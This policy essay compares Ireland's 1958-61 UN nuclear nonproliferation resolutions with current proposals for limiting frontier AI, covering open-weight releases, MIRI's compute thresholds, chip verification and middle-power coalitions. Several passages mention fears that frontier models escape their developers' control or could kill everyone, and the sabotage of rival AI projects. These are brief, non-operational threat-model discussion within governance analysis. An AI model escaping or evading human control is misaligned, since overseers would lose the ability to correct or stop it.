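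Ireland's diplomats had also given up a word that a great power disliked, replacing "give" with "relinquish control". That change narrowed the conduct the rule would forbid, but the Assembly still called for a treaty. In Geneva, Russia refused the word on which the treaty itself depended. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the Geneva result an "empty agreement" that would prolong the discussion for years.

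The consensus rule explains much of the difference. The General Assembly decides by majority, so Ireland did not need Soviet support in 1959 or American support in 1960. Under Geneva's consensus rule, whichever superpower disliked that year's text could have blocked it, and there might have been no 1961 text. But Austria's majority of 152 votes in 2023 did not lead to negotiations, because the states building the weapons could ignore it.

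The sponsors of a treaty on autonomous weapons also differ from Ireland in that they want the same restrictions on every state, including those that already have the weapons. This avoids the inequality that India and France objected to in the Irish proposal. But it would require the leading military powers to give up weapons that, as the campaigner Nicole van Rooijen pointed out after the conference, armies are already using.

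### How far these texts are from the Irish bargain

| | Not to transfer a capability? | Not to acquire one? | What it asks for instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Resolution, 1961 | Yes, from nuclear states | Yes, from all others | |
| Scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | No | No | Evidence and discussion |
| Military AI resolution, 2024 | No | No | Respect for international law, governments' views |
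| Finnish–Norwegian call, 2026 | No | No | Testing, incident reports, perhaps an institution |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No | No | Shared evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms |
| Autonomous weapons treaty sought by Austria and others | Probably, since weapon bans usually cover transfers | Yes, for banned weapons, from every state | |
| Geneva mandate, November 2026 | No | No | More drafting until 2028 |

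Only the autonomous weapons treaty would commit states not to acquire something, and it is still only a proposal. Even if adopted, it would not cover frontier models. A government could obtain the most capable model in the world, use it for hacking or biological research, and comply fully as long as it kept people in charge of its weapons.

The Finnish–Norwegian call concerns AI and comes from countries similar to Ireland, but its signatories are worried about a different danger from the one behind the Irish Resolutions. Aiken feared that each new owner of the bomb would make war more likely. The September signatories fear that a model will escape the control of the company that built it, which could happen even if there were only one such company. More developers would mean more chances of an escape, just as more nuclear states meant more chances of war, but the signatories did not make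 that argument. Perspektif reports that Stubb spoke in an interview about AI helping people to develop biological weapons. That danger does grow as more people get capable models, but the text he signed does not mention it.

These governments have not yet got as far on the spread of dangerous AI capabilities as Ireland had on nuclear weapons by 31 October 1958, when a committee agreed without dissent that the spread of nuclear weapons was a danger. They are more ambitious than Ireland was about institutions, since the September call at least raises the idea of one that could verify compliance.

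The September call's signatories also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. Article IV of the NPT met a similar demand about nuclear energy, but under that treaty non-nuclear states also renounced the bomb. The call would not require states to renounce anything in return for access.

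## What a bargain not to transfer and not to acquire would mean for frontier AI

No government has proposed the Irish bargain for AI, so the simplest way to test the idea is to write it out. The table rewrites the two operative paragraphs of UN resolution 1665 clause by clause. Nearly all the substance is in the first paragraph. The AI wording is only an illustration. A "covered model" is one above some agreed level of danger, which the clauses do not specify.

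| What resolution 1665 asks | Illustrative version for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| All states, above all the nuclear ones, should try to conclude an agreement | All states, above all those whose companies build covered models, should do the same | Yes |
| Nuclear states would not relinquish control of their weapons to states without them | States with covered models would not relinquish control of them to anyone, and would stop their companies from doing so | For models that stay on company servers, but not for weights already published |
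| Nuclear states would not pass on the information needed to make the weapons | The same states would not pass on the methods needed to train a covered model | Poorly, because researchers publish their methods and change jobs |
| Other states would not make the weapons or acquire control of them | Other states would not train covered models or obtain their weights, and would stop their companies from doing so | Only if someone can tell beforehand which models are covered |
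| All states should cooperate to these ends | Unchanged | Yes |

Two of the changes are unavoidable. Companies own the frontier models, so governments would have to make promises on the companies' behalf. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent, since the United States applied it to private firms through a 1998 law. The AI version also has to cover transfers to anyone, because a criminal group could use a dangerous model as easily as a state could. The NPT's phrase "any recipient whatsoever" therefore fits AI better than the Irish wording does.

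The Irish clause against relinquishing control of weapons applies surprisingly well to AI models. A company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to foreigners still controls it, since it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The clause would therefore allow hosted access, just as it allowed NATO's stockpiles, including the American warheads in West Germany. But West German crews could not use a warhead until the American president released it. A foreign customer uses the model every day and might get dangerous help before the company notices, so governments worried about misuse would have good reason to complain.

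### Weights, chips, methods and access

A model's weights are the nearest equivalent to a finished bomb, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and retrain it. They are also much easier to steal, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes protecting weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but considers it implausible to protect them from a rival superpower. Trying could take years and drive away foreign researchers. The paper says that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals.

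Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describes the bottleneck in its *Summary* of a draft treaty: Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and only ASML makes the machines TSMC needs. But harmless uses of AI need chips too, so a state that cannot buy any loses those uses along with the dangerous ones.

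Training methods are the hardest to withhold. MIRI's draft would restrict research itself, including work on training capable models with far less computing power. One of its precedents is the American "born secret" doctrine of 1946, under which nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment someone produces it. Restricting research goes well beyond resolution 1665, whose limits on information covered only what nuclear states told others.

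Access to a running model is the easiest to cut off, and the United States has already used export controls to do it. But customers who fear being cut off look for a model they can keep. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the French company Mistral is pitching its downloadable model to businesses that have this worry. So a strict rule on access could increase demand for open weights, which are harder to control. The NPT's negotiators dealt with a similar problem by promising non-nuclear states help with peaceful nuclear energy.

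### Open weights as a transfer to everyone

When a company publishes a model's weights, it gives up control of the model to everyone at once. In the autumn of 2026, companies in three countries did this with very capable models. Mistral published Large 4 in late October, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

These models are close behind the closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a broad index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and Ergo was 175 days behind. By 3 December, Kimi's gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. The gap to the best model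 in existence may be longer, since companies may reach these scores in private well before releasing a model.

The lag also varies widely between skills. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi scored 77.9% on one coding test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2%. On a scientific computing test, Kimi scored 35.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 70.2%. A rule about dangerous models would depend on specific skills, such as designing a pathogen, and an average lag of three months is weak evidence of the lag in those.

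Aiken could argue in 1958 that no nuclear power had yet given its weapons away, so he was asking governments to continue what they were already doing. An AI version would ask companies to stop releasing open-weight models, which they do every few months and advertise. Amazon, for example, says customers told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI". According to Mozilla, American officials debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

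Some developers already show a little restraint in releasing model weights. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing Kimi's weights and says this reduced the model's hacking skills (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Mistral planned about three weeks of testing by developers, security specialists and government authorities before publishing its weights. These steps were voluntary, and both companies still published their weights.

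The most promising version of the clause is therefore narrow and applies only to future models. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. Such a ban would probably spare the projects Mozilla defends, including speech models for the Māori language, an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves, and a Swiss public consortium's national model. It would also have to come soon. Ireland took three years to get from its first draft to resolution 1665, and if open models stay three or four months behind closed ones, they will have passed today's best closed models long before a similar campaign could finish.

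### Where to draw the line

A promise not to acquire something requires a definition of it. The NPT's negotiators could define a nuclear state as one that had exploded a device before 1967, but no single event marks the arrival of a dangerous AI model. Governments could instead limit the computing power used in training, what a model can do, or the use of AI to automate AI research.

MIRI's draft uses computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count the arithmetic operations in a training run and set these limits:

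- No new training run above 10²⁴ operations.
- No further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations.
- No run above 10²² operations without approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- No more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

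These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell chips for roughly two months. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100 and ran at 30% of capacity, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, six times the limit. So the draft would have stopped a French company from training a model that trails both Kimi and Ergo on most of the tests in Amazon's comparison.

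A fixed limit weakens over time because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to the draft's figures.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed to match a model trained with 10²⁴ in year 0 | H100s that can do what 16 did in year 0 |
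|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

A little over four years into the agreement, a developer could match the most capable model it had originally allowed without asking permission, because the training run would take fewer than 10²² operations. By then a fifth of an H100's computing power would do the work of the original 16 H100s, and some home computers are already that powerful. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

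The draft would let officials lower the limits, but if efficiency kept improving they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and think it would be wrong anyway, so they want to restrict research as well. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in this respect, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb, while new algorithms can cut the computing needed for a given AI capability to a third each year.

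A limit on what a model can do would track the danger more directly than a limit on computing power, and MIRI's team would prefer it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a test can show that a state has acquired a dangerous model only after the model is trained. This matters much less for a ban on transfers, because a developer can test a finished model before deciding whether to publish it. The bargain may therefore need different thresholds, based on measured capability for transfers and computing power for acquisition.

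Even a test before publication needs a margin of safety, since other people can improve a model once they have the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on further training, which raised its score on one of the company's own coding tests from 55.95% to 61.2%. Anyone with enough chips could do something similar to a published model. MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ for further training addresses this problem, though MIRI accepts that it cannot stop people from using models that are already public.

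The last option is to forbid fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, they say, a decade of progress would take a year. A ban would target the activity most likely to make every other limit obsolete. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, so governments would have to decide how much human involvement is enough. Inspectors would also struggle to recognise automated research, because an AI system doing research and one serving customers are both trained models running on chips.

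### What inspectors could count

Inspectors can weigh fissile material, and a shortfall suggests that someone has diverted some of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Chips are in some ways easier to track, because they have serial numbers and come from a few factories, while uranium is mined in many countries. Chips might even report their own location, which Hendrycks and colleagues say a chip can estimate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays. Scher and colleagues think controls built into chips will take another two to five years to become reliable, so for now they propose gathering the chips in buildings that inspectors can visit.

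Finding the chips that already exist is harder. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is difficult to hide, and MIRI's team thinks intelligence agencies could probably locate one with around 10,000. But at full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A secret project could do the same with 500 chips running at 40% of capacity for about two months. Those chips would cost roughly $16 million at the draft's prices.

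To find sites that small, the draft relies on national authorities with access to sales records, technicians and whistleblowers. This should work against a company hiding chips from its own government, but it works badly if the government is hiding them. Scher and colleagues concede this, and would add short-notice inspections and spying by the parties. The British objected in 1959 that nobody could check Aiken's promise unless inspectors counted every warhead. A treaty on AI chips has a similar problem, and the chips, unlike warheads, are in daily commercial use.

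An inspector who finds a chip also cannot tell from that what it is being used for, because the same hardware can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Inspectors cannot account for weights as they do for plutonium, where a theft leaves the inventory short, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. They therefore have to catch a forbidden model before or during training, because they cannot count the copies afterward.

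### More owners or the first owner

The bargain assumes that governments want to limit the number of owners. Aiken did, because he thought the existing nuclear powers deterred one another and newcomers would not. Whether governments want the same for AI depends on which danger they have in mind.

The risk of misuse fits Aiken's argument fairly well. If a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, each additional person with an unrestricted copy raises the chance that someone will try. A careful company might keep that model on its servers for years without harm, but publishing the weights would make it available to every terrorist group with enough hardware. A ban on transfers therefore reduces this danger even if the leading developers continue their work.

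Loss of control is different because the leader, which has the most advanced system, is the developer most likely to build one that nobody can control. A follower is mostly repeating steps the leader has already taken without disaster, though it may take less care. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. On that view, an exact copy of the Irish bargain would restrict the wrong developers, since Canada, Singapore and Switzerland would renounce frontier models while American and Chinese companies went on building more powerful ones.

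Fewer owners could still help indirectly if leaders take risks because rivals are close behind. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect officials in a race to tolerate even a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. But the United States and China would both keep frontier AI under the bargain, and the pressure on each comes mainly from the other. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, others would probably need a couple of years. Removing those more distant competitors would therefore not ease the pressure much.

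A third fear is that one country will use superintelligence to dominate the rest. Freezing the number of owners might make this worse by removing potential counterweights. The danger from the existing nuclear powers was a reason to want disarmament as well as nonproliferation, but Aiken could reasonably postpone disarmament because deterrence seemed to be holding. MIRI's draft and *Superintelligence Strategy* disagree mainly about whether anything similar restrains the leading AI powers.

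### Two plans for the leaders, and the charge of a cartel

Scher and colleagues modelled their first article on the NPT's, but their agreement would forbid everyone from building superintelligence. Its limits on training would apply to the United States and China as much as to anyone else. The agreement is closer to banning nuclear weapons before any existed than to freezing the number of countries that have them. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it is missing, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information and giving notice of large training runs.

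Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, rejects a moratorium, as do his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and that without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. They expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The sabotage would begin with spying and cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, extend to bombing data centres. Their plan uses nonproliferation only to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

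MIRI's draft partly answers the point about verification, since most of it concerns how to find and monitor chips. But verification would not make armed forces want these capabilities any less. The sabotage plan has its own weakness, because it requires each government to recognise a dangerous project in time and judge correctly how its rival will react to an attack.

| | Irish Resolution | MIRI draft | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
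|---|---|---|---|
| What the leading powers give up | Passing on weapons and know-how | Training above the limits, and some research | Nothing by treaty, though they risk sabotage |
| What other states give up | Making or acquiring the weapons | The same as the leaders | Little, unless others treat them as rogue |
| Who enforces it | Nobody | A US–Chinese council, with force as a last resort | The superpowers, against each other and against rogue actors |

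Critics could accuse each plan of protecting a cartel. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, opponents of chip export controls already say they would concentrate power and open the way to a world government. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has an interest in open software, warns more generally against letting one company control access to AI, as another once tried to do with the web. Both complaints apply to these two plans, though neither is aimed at them specifically.

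MIRI's draft is less cartel-like than the NPT on capability. In Coe and Vaynman's theory of the NPT, the superpowers kept their arsenals while making others go without, but under the draft they too would stop building toward superintelligence. It looks more cartel-like on power. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, and other governments could join its discussions only when the council chose them. States outside the agreement could not have unsupervised AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good argument for limits, but it does not explain why two governments should run them.

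Under the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the leading states give up nothing and decide which other states to trust. The paper does not treat ordinary small states as rogue, and it notes that even bitter rivals have cooperated to keep dangerous materials from terrorists. But its example of a smuggler is a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and sends them on to China, so a respectable small country could come under suspicion. The paper also predicts that possession of advanced chips will determine how rich and powerful a country is. If so, a country that renounced frontier AI would have to rent much of what its economy runs on from the states that had asked it to renounce, whereas a country that renounced nuclear weapons in 1968 could still build a modern economy.

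## Whether small high-talent states could start the norm before the great powers accept it

Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland could each put a draft resolution on AI nonproliferation before the General Assembly, but none of them has. Ireland had a minister who would spend years on the subject, freedom to continue when Washington objected, support from the rest of the government, and a willingness in both blocs to listen. The table shows how far each of the four countries meets those conditions. It also includes Finland and Norway, which launched the September call. The entries are rough judgements, especially on support at home.

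| | A leader who will spend years on it | Freedom if Washington objects | Support at home | A hearing from both great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | None yet, though it signed both 2026 calls | Limited: a NATO ally that sells most of its exports to the United States | Probable | Washington, less so Beijing |
| Israel | None | Very limited: depends on American arms | Doubtful | Washington only |
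| Singapore | None yet, though it signed the September call | Fair: no alliance treaty, but close defence ties | Probable if the cabinet wants it | Yes, the best of the six |
| Switzerland | None | Fair: neutral, but exposed to tariffs | Possible, but slow | Yes |
| Finland | President Stubb | Limited: in NATO since 2023 | Yes, the prime minister signed too | Washington, less so Beijing |
| Norway | Prime Minister Støre | Limited, though it defied Washington in 1960 | Yes, a government priority for 2027 | Washington, less so Beijing |

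The leaders of Finland and Norway have already taken up the subject. Stubb's term runs until 2030 and Støre's until 2029, so each has about as long as Aiken took to get from his first draft to resolution 1665.

Neutrality protects a small state less than it did in 1958. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over a Canadian tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August the United States put a 39% tariff on goods from neutral Switzerland, and agreed to lower it only in November. In 1958 Ireland was less exposed to American trade pressure because it sold most of its exports to Britain. Still, a resolution with no legal force would cost American companies nothing, so Washington would have less reason to retaliate over one than over a tax.

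Israel is the least suitable of the four. It has never joined the NPT, and other delegations would raise its undeclared nuclear weapons whenever it spoke about nonproliferation.

Singapore is probably the small state best suited to start the norm. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, groups it with South Korea and India as "technological swing states", which hedge between the United States and China and broker rules between them. In 1992 Singapore founded the Forum of Small States, an informal group at the UN that now has 108 members, or 56% of the Assembly. In 2025 it got researchers from American and Chinese institutions to agree on priorities for AI safety research. But a broker usually waits until both sides are nearly ready to agree, whereas Aiken proposed a text that the United States opposed. When 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, Singapore was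 the only state to abstain.

Switzerland can offer a venue, since it is due to host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. But its seven ministers decide collectively and its presidency changes every year, which makes a personal campaign like Aiken's difficult.

No single country in the table meets all four conditions. Norway and Singapore might meet them together, with Norway supplying the persistence and Singapore the access to Beijing.

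### What talent adds

Aiken had little to offer by renouncing the bomb, because Ireland could not have built one. The four high-talent states could offer more. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 chips. At the price in MIRI's draft treaty, which is for an older chip, that many would cost about $125 million, and any of the four governments could afford several times as much. They could not keep up with the leading American companies, but they could plausibly train a model some months behind. By promising not to train one, or not to publish its weights, they would therefore give up a real option. The promise would also cover the models that matter most for misuse, because strong open-weight models are also a few months behind the frontier.

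But these governments control their talent less than a government of the 1950s controlled its nuclear scientists. If Sweden had decided against a bomb in 1958, its weapons scientists would have had no bomb to work on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers in Zurich, who could go on helping to build American models even if Switzerland renounced frontier AI, unless the Swiss government also restricted foreign companies, at some cost to its economy.

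Expertise, which Ireland lacked, would help in drafting. Canada and Singapore have government institutes that study AI safety, and Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal, co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. These experts could help write a testable definition of a dangerous model, which is the hardest part of the text. NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers, including Canada, must now build international safety frameworks. It adds that they must work closely with Silicon Valley companies, so other governments might reasonably ask whose interests the experts were serving.

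All four countries also have an AI industry to protect. Cohere, a Toronto company, builds language models and has published the weights of several. Nvidia employs thousands of engineers in Israel. Swiss universities built the country's national model and published it for anyone to download. Even Ireland would find it harder to start such a norm now, because several American AI companies run their European business from Dublin.

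Dependence on American chips is a bigger handicap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 favoured partners buy AI chips almost freely. Canada, Finland, Norway and Ireland were on the list, but Israel, Singapore and Switzerland would have faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect, but the three governments had seen how easily Washington could ration their supply. These countries' talent would make them better than Ireland was at drafting a norm, but they would be less independent sponsors because their AI industries need American chips.

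### What Washington wants

In 1958 the United States shared Ireland's aim, and American law already barred transfers of nuclear weapons, so Aiken was asking the Americans to promise something they were already doing.

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports him saying that whoever masters the technology first wins. He conceded that "we have to be careful", and *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. He was therefore rejecting foreign supervision more than supervision in general.

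The leading companies are less hostile than the president. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him publicly, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the fears overblown. Trump replied that the existential threat was a "hoax". Aiken had no comparable support from company executives, because governments built the bombs. But company support could make a resolution look like an attempt to get around the American government.

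The American government's actions are closer to nonproliferation than the president's speech was. In June 2026 the administration used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) reports that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to both models less than two weeks after the company extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended both models for all users. The administration also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

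So the United States already has the legal power to stop a transfer and has used it, even against allies. That resembles the position in 1958, with two differences. The old law was a standing prohibition that bound the president, while officials issued the June order at their own discretion and reversed it within weeks. The June order also covered only the use of models on Anthropic's servers, which a company can cut off. The government has no general rule to stop a company from publishing weights, as Amazon did with Ergo in December, even though nobody can withdraw them afterward.

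A text that asked governments to keep control of the most dangerous models, by whatever national means they chose, would require little new from the United States. It would also ask other states not to acquire such models, which Washington should like. But any UN text on AI, whatever its wording, may now look to this administration like the scheme Trump rejected.

### What Beijing wants

Chinese statements have moved in the other direction. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency announced that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence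 explosion could threaten human survival.

This is stronger language than anything in the September call, but it concerns loss of control, while the Irish bargain deals with the number of owners. China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Call, and its companies have a commercial reason to oppose a limit on transfers, because they win foreign users by publishing weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the day after the planning agency's announcement.

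Aiken thought Moscow wanted an excuse to refuse the bomb to its allies. Beijing would need a similar motive to accept an AI nonproliferation norm, because for now it gains more from the publication of models than it loses. It might find one if somebody used a published Chinese model to help attack China, since the government could not recall the weights.

Another difficulty is deciding who counts as an owner. In 1958 neither superpower hoped to take away the other's bombs, and the fear was that more countries would get them. The United States now restricts chip exports partly to keep China behind in AI. A rule that limited ownership to the present owners would have to count China among them, much as Aiken counted France before its first nuclear test. American officials might object to this more than to anything in the rule about their own companies.

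The two governments are at least talking. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping soon after his speech, and Roytburg expected AI to come up. In November both leaders met Putin in Shenzhen. Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), wrote that the three agreed on nothing significant and called the summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling".

### A UN text every year

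The easiest course is to copy Ireland and bring a resolution to the Assembly each autumn. The first text could be as modest as the 1958 paragraph and recognise only that the spread of AI models able to help people make weapons of mass destruction is a danger to peace. Later texts could ask for a study of possible limits, then for voluntary restraint, and finally for a treaty. A modest text would almost certainly pass, as Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons did in 2023.

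Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks such efforts are close to useless. He writes that the UN has no real power over an issue if a major power does not want it to. He believes most powerful decision-makers have never heard of an earlier appeal for international "red lines" on AI. He also argues that public campaigns from abroad to constrain American AI do harm, because they let opponents in Washington dismiss safety as a foreign idea.

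Leicht's point about power is correct, but it also applied to Ireland. The Irish Resolutions compelled nobody and mainly supplied wording for later use, and the sponsors of an AI text could aim for the same. He also objects mainly to attempts to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and a rule about transfers would not change that. Leicht would probably answer that such a rule comes too late, since he calls the spread of harmful capabilities "a foregone conclusion" and wants middle powers to focus on defences.

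His argument about publicity is harder to answer. He thinks outside rules work best when they attract little attention and mid-level officials can settle the details. In 1961 American diplomats could bargain over the Irish wording because hardly anyone at home was paying attention. They would have less room to bargain under a president who follows the issue closely enough to attack AI regulation from the Assembly's podium.

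The proposal would most likely fail because of an early American vote against it, which the Irish proposal never faced. If the United States voted no in the first year, a later administration would have to reverse a public position to support it. The sponsors should therefore be willing to withdraw the draft after a vote on its least controversial paragraph, as Aiken did in 1958. They would also need to resist supporters who wanted a larger majority for a stronger text.

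### A treaty without the great powers

Canada showed that a middle-sized state can get a treaty quickly without the great powers. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Norway hosted the final negotiations, and 122 states signed in December 1997, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Even so, the United States largely stopped using and exporting these mines for many years, which suggests that a treaty can affect governments that refuse to join.

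The effect did not last. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Finland, which had joined the treaty in 2012, left in January 2026 because it shares a long border with Russia, which had never joined. Finland is also one of the two sponsors of the AI call, so its departure from the best example of this method is awkward. A state may renounce a weapon while it feels safe and want it back when a neighbour that made no such promise becomes threatening.

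The method was at its weakest with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Ireland was among the treaty's leading supporters, but no state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations or has joined since. Of the six countries in the table, only Switzerland voted for the treaty, and it has not signed. Canada, Israel, Finland and Norway did not attend the talks.

Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons than landmines because a few countries dominate its development. Dozens of countries made or used landmines, so a treaty without the great powers still covered much of the problem. But American and Chinese companies build nearly all the most capable AI models. A treaty without the United States and China would bind Mistral if France joined, and perhaps a few developers in the Gulf and East Asia, but none of the leading developers.

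It would also be a one-sided promise, which Aiken had thought unsafe. A country that renounced dangerous AI models under such a treaty would have no protection if an American or Chinese company published one. Neighbouring countries could download the model, and so could criminals inside its borders.

The best reply is that members could make their promises conditional. The treaty might take full effect only when both great powers joined, and until then require members to share tests, report incidents and keep their own companies from publishing models above an agreed level of danger. That would give negotiators a finished text to use later. In the meantime it would do little more than a resolution, although governments would already have worked out the definitions.

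### Economic pressure

A third group of proposals relies on a different kind of force. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* assumes that AI will soon automate most AI research, after which the leader's advantage can only grow. It predicts that the superpowers' race will end in one country's dominance, a loss of control or a major war. Middle powers cannot compete, and they cannot stop the race alone. They can ally with one superpower and hope that it wins and then respects their independence, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

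The same team, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, then designed an agreement for middle powers that would rather not take the bet. Members would accept inspections and limits on AI research like those in MIRI's draft. They would stop selling AI chips and related software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement crossed successive red lines in its research, the members would jointly impose sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. None of this would begin until the members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so early joiners would not have to confront a superpower alone.

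The four high-talent states are far below both thresholds. World GDP in 2025 was about $117 trillion and world population was about 8.2 billion, so the thresholds are roughly $23 trillion and 1.6 billion people.

| | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Switzerland | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Israel | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Singapore | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All four | 3.8% | 0.8% |
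| The four with Finland and Norway | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| The four with the whole European Union | 22% | 6% |
| The four with the European Union and India | 25% | 24% |
| Threshold | 20% | 20% |

The four would need about five times their combined GDP and 25 times their combined population. Adding the European Union would give them enough GDP but leave them more than a billion people short. The September call has a similar gap. France and nineteen of the twenty countries that signed at the launch have about 18% of world GDP but only 7% of world population.

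India could close the gap alone. Without it, the coalition would need several other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The population rule therefore gives India great influence. In the 1960s India objected to any bargain that restrained countries without nuclear weapons more than those with them. It might find this agreement easier to accept than the NPT, since the limits would apply to everyone.

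Population is also a poor guide to which countries could hurt a superpower's AI programme. The chip supply depends on ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that South Korean companies and one American firm dominate advanced memory. The Netherlands has 0.2% of the world's people but more leverage over AI than India. None of the four high-talent states controls a comparable step in the supply chain. The 20% rule makes more sense as a test of legitimacy, because a coalition of a few rich chip-making countries would look like another cartel.

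Leicht praises the proposal for its honesty about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks it would be impossible to sell. Members would have no way to back out and could gain a lot by defecting. Washington could also deal with them one by one instead of fighting the whole coalition. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* notes that Washington has an incentive to do this, and Canada's abandoned technology tax shows how quickly it can work. The coalition's designers answer that it could punish members who left, and that governments would hold firm if they believed superintelligence might end their independence or kill their citizens. Governments that believed this probably would hold firm, but few have acted as if they do.

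The designers concede that timing is another weakness. A superpower that thinks superintelligence is near may accept enormous economic losses for a chance at permanent dominance. The pressure would work best years before the danger was obvious, but that is also when the coalition would be hardest to assemble.

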